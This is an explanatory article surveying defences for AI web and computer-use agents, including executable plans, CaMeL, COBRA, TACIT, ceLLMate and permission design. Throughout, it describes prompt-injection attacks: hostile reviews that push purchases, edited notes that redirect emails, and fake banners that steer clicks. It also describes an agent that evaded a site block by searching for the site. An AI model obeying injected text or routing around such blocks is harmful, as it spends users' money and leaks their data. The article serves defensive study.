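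Few systems offer any kind of undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Institutions outside AI sometimes provide one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that banks can void fraudulent transactions, but warns that users may supervise their agents less carefully if someone else bears the cost of mistakes.

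A program can often choose an action that is easier to reverse. It can deactivate the test accounts instead of deleting them, archive emails, or save a message as a draft. For a purchase, it can fill the cart and let the user place the order.

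## Can hostile page content take over an executable plan?

None of the accidents so far required an attacker. But public websites also carry text from strangers, some of whom may want the agent to make a mistake. Suppose a user asks for the best noise-cancelling headphones under $200, and the seller of a $2,000 pair posts a review that orders AI agents to ignore the budget and buy that pair, an attack called prompt injection. A person would disregard the review, but a language model receives the user's request and the review as one stream of text, so it may follow the review.

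Piet and colleagues separate such attacks from ordinary deception, which they leave out of their argument because it could fool a human shopper just as well. Fake praise posted by the seller of a $190 pair is one example. An executable plan that sorts by rating will still choose the product with the fake ratings.

They also assume that the attacker is a third party, such as a reviewer, advertiser or forum user, and that the website's owner is honest because cheating customers would damage the site's reputation. Trusting the owner is reasonable for a large shop but less so for an unknown one.

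### Why a fixed program is harder to hijack

Piet and colleagues at UC Berkeley begin their case for executable plans with what a web page contains. A product page can combine the seller's description, customer reviews, advertisements and text in parts of the page that people never see. An agent can't skip what strangers wrote, because many tasks consist of reading it.

In a step-by-step agent, the model reads hostile page text while choosing the next action, which the agent then performs with the user's logged-in account. Named operations don't prevent the text from influencing that choice. An agent asked to summarize reviews may call `get_reviews`, read a hostile review and then call `add_to_cart`. Both calls have the right types and work as documented, but the user never asked to buy anything.

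An executable plan changes the order. The model writes the program from the user's request and the documentation, before anything reads the page:

```
reviews = get_reviews(product.id)
summary = ask_model("Summarize these reviews", reviews, schema=str)
report(summary)
```

The runtime then carries out only these instructions. It blocks functions such as Python's `eval`, which would execute text as code, and it treats the quarantined model's answer as a value. Whatever the reviews contain, this program can't buy headphones, because it has no line that buys anything, so the worst result is a false summary. Piet and colleagues conclude that page content can change a program's values and the branches it takes, but cannot add an action.

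The same distinction exists in ordinary software security:

```
eval(page_text)              # the page supplies instructions
quantity = int(page_text)    # the page supplies a number
```

The first line allows arbitrary code execution, since whoever controls the text can choose what code runs. The second allows at most a data-only attack, in which the program runs as written but with a bad value. For agents, Piet and colleagues call the corresponding attacks control-flow hijacking and outcome manipulation.

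I find no gap in the reasoning, but it holds only if each operation does just what its description states and the model has not read hostile text before writing the program. Even then, an attacker could still steal money by supplying a false recipient for a payment. A fixed program limits the damage to the worst that program could do with any values it might be given.

### CaMeL

The idea of separating the two models predates its use on websites. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed an assistant with a privileged model, which has tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) fixed a flaw in this proposal and turned it into a working system.

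Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the flaw with a request to send Bob the document he asked for in the last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. The program could be:

```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
address = ask_model("Bob's email address?", notes, schema=Email)
name = ask_model("Which document did Bob want?", notes, schema=str)
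send_email(to=address, attachment=get_file(name))
```

Someone who can edit the notes can get the quarantined model to return a different address. The program then sends the document to the attacker, even though no instructions have been added to the program.

CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter for a restricted version of Python. The interpreter tags every value with its source and who may read it. Since `address` comes from the notes, it inherits their tags. (CaMeL's term for these tags is "capabilities", though they label data and don't grant the program permissions.) Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call. A policy for email might allow known recipients and require the user's approval for all others.

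CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools for banking, travel, messaging and office work. In a passage that Willison quotes, they write that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark. A later test by others, *AutoDojo* (2026), supports the security part of this claim. Fewer than 7% of attacks on CaMeL succeeded with each model tested, while the standard attacks succeeded 50.4% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash without any defence.

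However, AgentDojo is a fairly easy setting for a plan written in advance. CaMeL's programs for it averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches, according to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark also has a fault that makes defences look less useful than they are. In one example from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the task is to pay a bill, but the attack text replaces the bill, so no agent could complete the task however well it resisted the attack.

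CaMeL's developers say they have not solved prompt injection. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users have to approve the exceptions.

CaMeL also discovers a forbidden call only when the program reaches it, by which time earlier steps may have changed something. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, move part of the check to before the run. Their software turns the program into a finite set of states, one for each point in the code, and a model checker tests rules on every path through them. One rule is:

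AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "in every state on every path", and a value is tainted if it derives from an untrusted source. The rule therefore forbids any payment whose recipient or amount derives from such a source. If a program breaks a rule, the planner receives the path that breaks it and can write a new program, still without having received any text from outside.

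This kind of check can determine where a value will come from but not what it will be. A similar rule for email would reject the program for Bob's document even if the notes contain his real address, whereas CaMeL's run-time policy could compare the address with the user's contacts. The checker also rejects some safe programs because it treats loops as if they could repeat any number of times.

### How much of WebArena is exposed

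Piet and colleagues also judged how much hostile text could affect each WebArena task. They call the 19% of tasks that need quarantined calls "safe with influence", because hostile text could change the outcome but not add actions. They judged the other 81% to be safe from prompt injection and found no task that requires replanning.

These are judgements, not results of runs, and they assume complete, trusted interfaces. One person first labelled each site's tasks, and all six annotators then discussed the labels until they agreed, so there is no measure of how often two people would have agreed independently.

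The zero for replanning may also come from the way researchers build benchmarks, because a task needs a fixed goal for an evaluator to score it. Piet and colleagues' example of a task that requires replanning is reading one's emails and completing all the action items in them. People might well want an agent to do that, but WebArena contains no task like it.

The tasks in this 19% carry very different risks. If an attacker influences a search for posts that recommend a single book, the user gets a bad recommendation. In another task, which is to delete negative reviews, the model's answer determines which reviews the program deletes.

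How the program asks can make a large difference here:

```
# one call for all reviews
verdicts = ask_model(reviews, schema=list[bool])

# one call for each review
verdicts = [ask_model(r, schema=bool) for r in reviews]
```

If the program judges all the reviews in one model call, an instruction in one review can change the verdicts on the others, so a single hostile customer might get the program to delete every honest review. With a separate call for each review, the instruction can change only the verdict on that customer's own review. ActionEngine's program for the book task uses one call for all posts, which is cheaper and faster. Separate calls are probably worth the extra money and time for a program that deletes or approves things.

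Separate calls don't help when a single answer determines the outcome. In the program that approves a code change, for example, an attacker who submits the change also writes the text that the model evaluates.

### Clicks that depend on a screenshot

Piet and colleagues rely on operations with a fixed meaning. Foerster and colleagues tested what happens without them, in agents that operate a whole computer from screenshots. Their planner writes the complete program before it sees the screen. It has to prepare for many situations, so most actions follow a pattern of looking, verifying and acting, roughly like this:

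```
screen = observe()
if verify(screen, "a cookie banner is visible"):
    click(find("the button that closes the banner"))
```

The functions `observe` and `find` call a quarantined model that can read images, and `verify` calls a model that compares the observation with the expected condition. The programs average about 41 tool calls and 40 branches. Roughly half of each program is fallback code that a given run never uses.

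The text of the program is fixed, but the page affects both whether the click happens and where it lands. If an advertisement looks enough like a cookie banner, the model may return the advertisement's coordinates, and the agent clicks through to the advertiser's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because the attacker gets the program to take a branch that its planner wrote for another purpose.

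One defence compared the model's answer with the page's DOM, and another used a second model as a check. The DOM comparison stopped the fake banner in a simple static advertisement but failed with a more flexible advertising format that let the attacker change the DOM's contents too. The second model could not reliably distinguish fake banners from real ones without also blocking legitimate clicks. An attack with subtly altered images got past even the strictest setting.

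ActionEngine's ordinary clicks are less exposed to hostile content because each uses a locator from the map instead of having a model choose a position on the screen. The locator can still match the wrong element after a redesign, but to cause a wrong click, an attacker would have to add a matching element to the page, which most websites prevent.

Planning without seeing the screen greatly reduced performance. Foerster and colleagues report that their agent retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. This figure is based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently solved step by step. With the separate planner, the agent solved 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) with a single attempt.

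### COBRA

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents COBRA, a system that limits what each branch may do. After the planner has written the program, and before anything reads the screen, COBRA adds constraints to each branch, such as which websites it may contact, which requests it may send and which values these may contain. If the user's request lacks a critical value, such as the recipient of a payment, and the plan has no authorized source for it, COBRA asks the user at this stage.

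During the run, two proxies (programs between the agent and the outside world) inspect every web request and MCP call. Suppose that a branch permits a purchase for at most $50 and the quarantined model reads a price of $40 on the page. If the page then sends a request with a price of $80, the proxy blocks it, whichever button the agent clicked, because the proxy checks the request that the click produces.

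To test this, Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench, with 101 tasks in areas such as banking, warehouse logistics and medication doses. COBRA blocked all 199 attacks. Of the attacks that could also be run against other agents, 94.4% succeeded against a step-by-step agent and 89.5% against the earlier design with a separate planner. COBRA blocked legitimate actions in four of 138 runs without an attack, and the claim that it keeps 97% of its usefulness is based on this result.

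The result of zero is encouraging, but it comes from a benchmark that the same team designed around COBRA's components. An attack counts as successful only if its action violates a constraint in force at that point, so the test might not reveal constraints that are too loose. The attackers also could not adapt to the particular program. The step-by-step agent used a model with only 7 billion parameters, so the 94.4% is weak evidence of how a current frontier model would do.

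Tests on WASP, another team's benchmark of attacks on agents that use GitLab and a Reddit-like forum, show how much COBRA depends on descriptions of the website. When COBRA was given only the websites the agent could contact, it blocked the five attacks that used another site, but all 14 that stayed on the same site succeeded. In one of these, the user wanted to comment on an issue, and the attack was meant to change the project's access keys instead. With an approved list of the site's requests, which Zingrillo and colleagues call an agent sitemap, COBRA blocked all 19. Two further attacks changed only the meaning of a comment that the agent was allowed to post, so no rule about requests could detect them.

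In the $200 headphones example, the proxy also may not see the price, because many shops send only the product's identifier at checkout. COBRA would then have to read the price from the screen, where a model may confuse it with a number in an advertisement. An operation that returns the price from the shop's own data avoids this problem.

The 97% also leaves out most of what COBRA costs in usefulness, because it covers only tasks that the team designed for STEER-Bench. On 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld-MCP, with up to five attempts each, Zingrillo and colleagues measured these completion rates:

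| Model | Step by step | COBRA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.0% | 38.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| UI-TARS 7B, with GPT-5 as planner in COBRA | 23.5% | 36.8% |

When both designs used the same model, COBRA completed far fewer tasks than the other. It did better only where it paired a weak model with a much stronger planner. Merging five candidate programs into one with more fallbacks raised the number of tasks solved on the first attempt from 78 to 105, but most tasks were still unsolved.

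ActionEngine and Baya, by contrast, completed more tasks than the step-by-step agents they were tested against. They had descriptions of the websites' operations, while COBRA's planner had to guess what would appear on the screen. The loss therefore seems to come more from planning without such descriptions than from keeping hostile text away from the planner.

### How hostile text can reach the planner

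A map creates its own risk if a model builds it from live pages. Piet and colleagues describe how an attacker could post instructions where the model will read them while it writes an operation. The model might then write a `get_reviews` function that also sends the user's data somewhere else. Every later program that calls the function would be compromised, even though its planner read only the user's request and the documentation.

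One suggestion is to build operations from trusted material, such as the website's source code or the traffic of a test account filled with harmless content. Software should also check that an operation described as reading data sends no requests that change anything, and a person should review the operation before any program uses it. Doing this for thousands of websites that keep changing is an open problem.

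Zingrillo and colleagues also built a crawler, MESA, that drafts sitemaps from live websites. For 18 of 26 forum tasks from WebArena, the draft contained everything the task needed. The website's owner is supposed to correct the draft, and each user must then approve it. COBRA stores a cryptographic hash of the approved version, so it detects any later change and prompts the user to approve again. This prevents someone from secretly changing a description, but a careless reviewer could still approve a harmful one.

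### ActionEngine's crawler and Patcher

Zhong and colleagues designed ActionEngine to save time and money, and they did not test it against hostile content. In an ordinary run, it keeps the planner away from the live page, as Piet and colleagues recommend, but the parts that build and repair the map are exposed to live pages.

The crawler is itself a step-by-step agent. It reads whatever people have posted and can control the browser, so a hostile post could influence it. If the crawler uses a logged-in account, the attack could do damage before the user gives the agent any task.

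The crawler also writes the descriptions that the planner depends on. A false description could lead the planner to use the wrong operation in every later task on that website. The validation phase would probably miss this, because it checks whether locators find an element and whether the output has the declared format. An operation can pass both checks and still do more than described.

Some text from strangers reaches the planner even if nobody has misled the crawler. The map includes sample output from `ReadPosts` to show the planner how to parse it, and the published sample contains a forum post's title and its submitter's username. That title is harmless, but an attacker could submit a post whose title contains an instruction. Replacing the samples with invented posts of the same form would prevent this with almost no effort.

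The Patcher is more dangerous, because it works step by step on the live page and can change both the program and the map. A hostile comment on the page where the program failed could take over the current task and, by changing the map, affect later ones. Slow pages and outdated locators cause enough failures that an attacker doesn't have to cause one.

The tests on WebArena could not reveal this risk, since its copies of websites contain no attackers.

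A safer version could let the Patcher propose changes without applying them. For a broken locator, it could return a new locator as data, and ordinary software could check that it still points to the same kind of element. A person could review changes to descriptions before they enter the map. The failed task would have to wait, but a hostile comment could no longer change the map by itself.

### Three safer fallbacks

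Piet and colleagues propose three ways to handle a failure that the program did not foresee.

The runtime can stop and report a structured error to the user. This is the safest choice but often the least convenient, especially if the program has already cancelled one appointment but hasn't booked the next.

The system can also write a new program using only trusted information, such as an error code and the user's answer to a question. Ordinary error messages aren't safe to use because they may contain text from the page. If a program calls `int` on a review instead of a number, Python's message includes the text it failed to convert, so the planner would read the attacker's words. A code such as `PRICE_NOT_A_NUMBER` contains nothing from the page. An attacker may still be able to choose which error occurs, but this gives them far less influence than free text would.

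The last option is to continue step by step, but only after the user agrees and with fewer permissions. The agent could be limited to reading, or it could ask before each change. An agent limited to reading can still leak private data, because opening a web address sends any data in the address to the site's owner. The agent should therefore also stay on the websites that the task needs.

### The case for keeping the loop

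Many developers prefer to keep the step-by-step agent and make it harder to mislead. They can train the model to prioritize the user's instructions over page text, or have a monitor check each action against the user's request before the agent performs it. Neither approach needs a map of the website or an approved list of its operations, so both work on sites the agent has never visited. The agent can also still change its search after an empty result.

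Piet and colleagues answer that training a model to resist hostile content suits the loop badly, because the model is supposed to let what it reads influence its next action. They also cite recent attacks that adapted to such defences and broke them. They argue that monitors need someone to write rules for every situation and people to approve whatever the rules don't cover.

Willison objects to any defence that only works most of the time, since an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. That is a strong argument against giving an agent with such a defence access to a bank account, but a 1% failure rate may be acceptable for an agent that compares hotel prices without being logged in to anything.

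The two approaches also work well together. A fixed program does not stop a quarantined model from misjudging a review, so a more resistant model would make executable plans safer too. COBRA's proxies are a kind of monitor whose rules the planner derives from the user's task. This partly answers the objection that people cannot write rules for every situation, but only where the planner can foresee the branches.

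Open-ended tasks remain the best argument for the loop. No planner can write a complete program for "complete all the action items in my emails" without knowing what the emails ask for. A model with no other tools could draft a list of the items, and the user could delete any that look wrong before the system writes a separate program for each of the rest. This keeps the user in control, but having to check every item may limit how much work the agent saves.

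## How can generated code be confined?

Checks and reviews miss some mistakes, so a program should run with no more permissions than its task needs. Two things need protection: the computer that runs the code, and the accounts in which the user is logged in. Suppose a program that should only compare prices contains these two lines:

```
open("/home/anna/passwords.txt").read()
place_order(cart)
```

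A process sandbox, which separates a running program from the rest of the computer, stops the first line because the file doesn't exist inside the sandbox. It doesn't stop the second line, because the order goes out over a connection the sandbox permits. The program needs that connection to compare prices on the shop's website, which it reaches through a browser where Anna is logged in.

### Protecting the computer

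The innermost layer is a restricted interpreter. ActionEngine runs the Python parts of a program in an interpreter that offers only listed functions and modules, such as `math` and `json`, and blocks access to files and the network. Piet and colleagues propose an interpreter that allows approved library functions, the website's operations and quarantined model calls, and bans `eval` and `exec`.

These restrictions hardly limit an executable plan. A coding agent needs files and shell commands, but a program that buys headphones only has to filter a list, compare some numbers, and call named operations for everything else.

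The operations still need a browser with network access. In Zhong and colleagues' description of ActionEngine, clicks leave the interpreter as Playwright calls, so the restrictions on the Python code don't limit what a click can do. It is sensible to run the code and the browser in separate processes and let the code send only an operation's name and inputs. The login cookies, which identify the user to a website, then stay in the browser, where the code can't copy them.

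Restrictions inside a language runtime have failed before, so the interpreter should run inside a second barrier that the operating system enforces. The barrier can be a container or a virtual machine that holds none of the user's files and has limits on memory and processor time. The time limit also ends a program stuck in a loop.

The next layer is a list of permitted network destinations. If a program tries to send Anna's address to a server that isn't on the list, the connection fails. But the list doesn't prevent misuse of a permitted destination. For example, the program could still publish her address in a product review on the shop's own website.

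The same problem arises when an agent is allowed both to read a confidential contract and to send prompts to a model in the cloud. It can leak the contract by including the text in a prompt, without exceeding its permissions. A sandbox controls access to each resource but not how data moves between them.

### Capabilities in the type system

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT ("Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types"), a system built at EPFL that finds such leaks before the code runs. The agent writes its code in Scala 3, and the compiler rejects code that uses a resource without the right capability.

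A capability is an ordinary value that the program must hold in order to use something. To write to a file, for example, the agent's code first has to request a folder:

```
requestFileSystem("/contracts") {
  val f = access("/contracts/summary.md")
  f.write("Two clauses have changed.")
}
```

The request creates a capability for that folder and gives it to the code between the braces. The value `f` is also a capability, but for a single file. Code that has neither capability can't write to the file or create a capability for itself. Network access works the same way, with a list of permitted hosts in place of the folder.

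The capability for the folder expires when the block ends. In one test run, the compiler rejected an agent's code for trying to return a list of file handles from the block, which would have let later code keep using them.

Capabilities are an old idea in computer security, but most systems check them only while a program runs. Scala 3 can record them in types. The type of a function includes its capture set, which lists the capabilities that the function might use:

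```
String -> String         // uses no capability
String ->{f} String      // may use the file f
```

The first kind of function, called pure, can compute a result from its input but can't write to a file, send a request or otherwise affect the outside world. The compiler works out the capture sets itself. If a function contains a branch that writes to `f`, `f` is in its capture set, even if that branch never runs.

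TACIT uses pure functions to protect confidential data. When the agent's code reads a protected file, it gets the text inside a container called `Classified`. The code can't take the text out. It can only hand the container's `map` method a function to apply to the text, and `map` accepts only pure functions. Here `f` is an ordinary, unprotected file:

```
val secret: Classified[String] = readClassified("key.txt")

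secret.map(s => s.length)              // accepted
secret.map { s => f.write(s); s }      // rejected
```

The first function only measures the length of the text, so it is pure. The result is a number in a new `Classified` container. The second function writes the text to `f` before returning it unchanged, so its type is `String ->{f} String`, which `map` doesn't accept. The compiler reports an error, and none of the code runs.

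If the code prints a classified value, the user sees the content in their terminal, while the model that controls the agent receives only "Classified(\*\*\*\*)". If a task requires understanding the text, the code can pass it to a second, trusted model that runs locally and returns its answer in a `Classified` container. For example, the agent can get a contract summarised without reading the contract or the summary.

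Ordinary Scala has features that get around the type system, such as unchecked type conversions. TACIT compiles the agent's code in safe mode, which forbids these features and restricts the code to safe library functions. An error message might contain part of the secret, so the runtime catches errors and turns them into ordinary values, which can stay in the container.

An agent that uses TACIT still submits its code one piece at a time, whereas an executable plan would be a single piece of code that the compiler checks as a whole.

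### TACIT's results and limits

To test for leaks, Odersky and colleagues set up a software project with a secret folder containing passwords for online services, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections and added 11 malicious requests, some from a supposed administrator. Each model went through these 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in `Classified` containers and once with the secrets as plain text.

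| Model | Leaks, plain text | Leaks, `Classified` | Tasks completed, plain text | Tasks completed, `Classified` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 131 | 0 of 131 | 83.3% | 99.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 of 131 | 0 of 131 | 88.3% | 90.0% |

The models resisted most of the attacks on their own, so only 13 of the 262 plain-text trials are evidence that the container prevents leaks. The better reason to trust TACIT is that the compiler applies the same rule to all code, whichever model wrote it. Sonnet's lower completion rate with plain text may have little to do with the protection, because Sonnet often ran out of time and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

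Agents performed about as well when they wrote typed Scala as when they didn't. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On 300 real programming problems from SWE-bench Lite, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of about five problems. In the customer-service tests, the compiler rejected at most 8% of the code, and the agents had to try again.

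Odersky and colleagues also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, the benchmark CaMeL's developers had used to test their system. One of 1,926 attacks succeeded, and only because the agent quoted a hotel review that recommended a different hotel. They describe TACIT's task completion rate as comparable to CaMeL's. This is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with which TACIT did better in two of the four areas. With o4-mini-high, TACIT did worse in all four, completing 52.9% of office tasks against CaMeL's 81.4%.

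The AgentDojo version also seems to loosen the rule about pure functions. According to the model's instructions, side effects inside `map` happen immediately, and the published `sendMoney` operation doesn't require a capability. This may have been unavoidable, since a program that pays a bill has to extract the amount from it. But it means the good result probably comes from keeping hostile text away from the model that writes the code, and the compiler would not have stopped a payment to the wrong person.

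TACIT's guarantee depends on the Scala compiler, the library that provides capabilities, the runtime and any trusted local model all being correct. The reusable part of the library is only about 1,000 lines long, so people can review it. Computer-checked proofs exist for the core of the type system but not yet for safe mode.

Some leaks remain possible. Code could reveal one bit of a secret by running longer for one value than for another. If the agent may start external programs, the types don't restrict what those programs do. Code that is safe in this sense can still give a wrong answer.

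### Illustration: capabilities in an online shop

None of these tests involved a browser. As an illustration, suppose someone wrote a TACIT-style library for an online shop, with one capability for reading the site and another for ordering:

```
def readReviews(item: Product)(using Shop): List[String]
def choose(items: List[Product], reviews: List[String]): Product
def placeOrder(item: Product, quantity: Int)(using Checkout): Receipt
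```

The word `using` names the capability that a function needs. A program that orders two pairs of headphones could be:

```
requestShop("shop.example") {
  val items = search("headphones")
  val best = choose(items, items.flatMap(i => readReviews(i)))

  requestCheckout(maxOrders = 1, maxTotal = 400) {
    placeOrder(best, 2)
  }
}
```

The function `choose` doesn't have the `Checkout` capability, so the compiler would reject the program if the model wrote a version of `choose` that also placed an order. A reader who wants to know what the program can buy therefore only has to read the inner block, even if the rest is 200 lines long.

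Types alone couldn't limit the program to one order and $400, because the total is not known until the program runs. The library would have to check both limits when the program calls `placeOrder`.

### Checking the browser's requests

The limits in that library apply only to orders that go through `placeOrder`. If another operation buys something by clicking the wrong button, the library won't detect the purchase. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead checks the requests that the browser sends to the website, much as COBRA's proxies do. It is a Chrome extension designed for step-by-step agents, but it would work equally well for a program.

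An early experiment shows why they didn't restrict the agent's actions instead. They blocked an agent from going directly to the website Hacker News, but it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked on the result.

ceLLMate also relies on an agent sitemap, the list of a website's requests and what they do. Part of the example that Meng and colleagues give for Amazon, slightly shortened, is:

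| Request | Action |
| --- | --- |
| `GET /gp/cart/view.html` | ViewCart |
| `POST /cart` | UpdateCart |
| `POST /checkout/.../place-order` | PlaceOrder |

The website's developers, or someone else the user trusts, also write policies that allow an action, forbid it or allow it under a condition. For example, when a user asks the agent to view the cart and check out if the total is under $50, a model selects one policy that allows viewing the cart and another that allows orders up to a maximum, which it sets to $50. The model receives only the user's request and the policy descriptions, so text on a web page can't influence the selection. The user confirms the policies in a dialog, and they stay the same until the user changes them.

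Enforcing the $50 limit takes extra work because Amazon's order request doesn't contain the total. The extension has to read the total from the checkout page and save it, since that page is gone by the time the browser sends the order. The saved total may be out of date if the agent changed the quantity just before ordering. ceLLMate therefore slows down actions that follow each other too quickly, which would affect a fast program more than an agent that waits for a model at every step.

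The agent could also buy two carts of $49 each without breaking the rule. To prevent this, ceLLMate can count the order requests and block any after the first.

With suitable policies, ceLLMate blocked the prompt injections in the WASP benchmark and increased running time by 7.25% to 15%. In a separate test, models selected the right policies with more than 94% accuracy. The task fails if a model selects too few policies, and the agent can do things the task doesn't require if it selects too many.

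ceLLMate has drawbacks besides its running time. It refuses requests that don't name a website, such as "purchase a coffee maker", although many people would phrase the task like that. Somebody also has to write the sitemap and keep it up to date. Meng and colleagues wrote one with 51 entries by hand for GitLab. If an action is missing from the sitemap, ceLLMate doesn't protect the user against it. When a redesign moves the total to another part of the page, the extension may no longer find it, as can happen to a program with an old locator.

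### Finding the smallest set of permissions

For agents that call a service's tools instead of clicking, *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) is designed to grant only the permissions that a task needs. Many services already offer a choice of permissions through OAuth, the standard behind the dialogs where you allow an app to, for instance, read your calendar. Some of these permissions include others, so an app that is allowed to manage your email can usually read it too.

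According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope derives an order among the permissions from such relationships and then solves an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables are whole numbers. A simple version of such a problem is:

minimise Σₚ cₚ · xₚ

subject to Σₚ∈P(t) xₚ ≥ 1 for every tool call t

Here xₚ is 1 if the user grants permission *p* and 0 otherwise, cₚ measures how much the permission exposes, and P(t) is the set of permissions that would each be enough for the call *t*. The solution is the set of permissions that covers every call with the least total exposure. This suits executable plans well because the program already lists all the operations it might call, whereas someone has to predict them for a step-by-step agent.

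There may be more than one smallest set of permissions. Suppose a program has to view a shopping cart, and either of two permissions would allow this. One also allows changing the cart, and the other also allows reading past orders. Neither includes the other, so the choice depends on whether the user cares more about the cart or about their privacy. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their solution is unique. Meng and colleagues require a website's policies to form a partial order and write that this makes the least permissive choice unambiguous. But a partial order can contain two options of which neither includes the other, so this requirement doesn't guarantee a single least permissive choice.

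OAuth permissions are also too coarse for many tasks. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a permission that allows an agent to make transfers but can't limit it to sending $100 to Bob. Common software for building agents has a similar gap. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, and found that by default all three let developers choose which tools a model can use but don't check whether each call, with its actual values, is authorised.

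A limit on the values blocks more mistakes, but it can also block legitimate actions. If shipping brings the total to $51, a $50 limit stops an order the user would have accepted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that tests of permission systems measure wrongly denied actions and the burden on users as well as the share of attacks prevented.

### What users approve

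The last layer is the user, who can approve an executable plan once as a whole instead of approving every click. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) names two systems, ACE and Devin, that ask the user to approve a plan. In most products, the user approves one command at a time and sees only that command, on a single line.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the five commercial agents it reviewed rely heavily on asking the user for permission. The alternative is often a second model that reviews each action, and users may have little or no control over it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems of this kind missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

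People quickly tire of permission prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they use "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away, and only three said they read prompts carefully. The sample was small and recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, but a larger collection of evidence points the same way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do; some reports belong to both groups. Incident reports can't show how often a prompt prevented damage, because nobody reports those cases.

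*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that habit, fatigue or the need to get on with work may explain frequent approval just as well as trust in the agent does.

Approving a program once avoids most permission prompts, but users still have to understand what they are approving. One of the uninformative prompts in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* was a request to run `python3 setup.py`. The request looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Someone who approves an executable plan without reading it makes the same mistake, and many users can't read Python.

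It would be more useful to show them what the program can change:

```
Can place 1 order at shop.example, for at most $400
Can give shop.example your name and home address
Cannot send messages or delete anything
```

Ordinary software can produce this list from the operations in the program and their limits. If a model wrote the list, it might leave out an important action. ceLLMate's dialog already works somewhat like this, showing each policy's name, description and maximum amount.

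The design of permission prompts can also affect what users allow. *Options, Not Clicks* tested Conleash, a system that lets users choose how broad a permission to grant instead of offering only "allow" or "deny". Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts.

A summary of single actions can still hide a problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a user needs to judge an action may lie outside that action. "Send report.pdf to Bob" looks harmless to someone who doesn't know that an earlier step copied everyone's salaries into the report. An executable plan contains both steps before either has run, so software could trace the data and show "Send salaries to Bob" instead. With a step-by-step agent, the user may have approved copying the salaries an hour before being asked to approve sending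 the report.

The user can't approve values that aren't known yet, such as the product and its price, so the program still needs a confirmation just before the order. Two prompts per task are far fewer than one per click, so people may be more willing to read them.

### One order through all the layers

Suppose Anna asks for two pairs of the best-reviewed headphones under $200 each, and the model writes this program:

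```
items = [p for p in search_products("headphones") if p.price < 200]
best = choose(items)
set_cart(best.id, quantity=2)
confirm(read_cart())
place_order(address=home)
```

In this example, the program runs in a restricted interpreter inside a container. It can reach only the shop, and a check on the browser's requests allows one order of up to $400. A type system like TACIT's has also checked the program, and `choose` has no capability to change anything. The table shows which layer would stop various faults first.

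| Fault | Stopped by |
| --- | --- |
| The program tries to open Anna's password file | The restricted interpreter |
| The program gets past the interpreter and tries again | The container, which doesn't hold the file |
| `choose` publishes Anna's address in a review | The compiler, before the program runs |
| `set_cart` also sends her address to another website | The list of network destinations |
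| The program orders 20 pairs for $3,900 | The $400 limit |
| The program orders again after a timeout | The limit of one order |
| The program picks a case instead of headphones | Anna, if she reads the confirmation |

The limit of one order counts requests, so if the first request never reached the shop, the limit also blocks the second attempt that Anna would have wanted.

Some faults pass through every layer. For example, if the browser is logged in to the wrong account, Anna would notice in time only if the confirmation showed the account's name.
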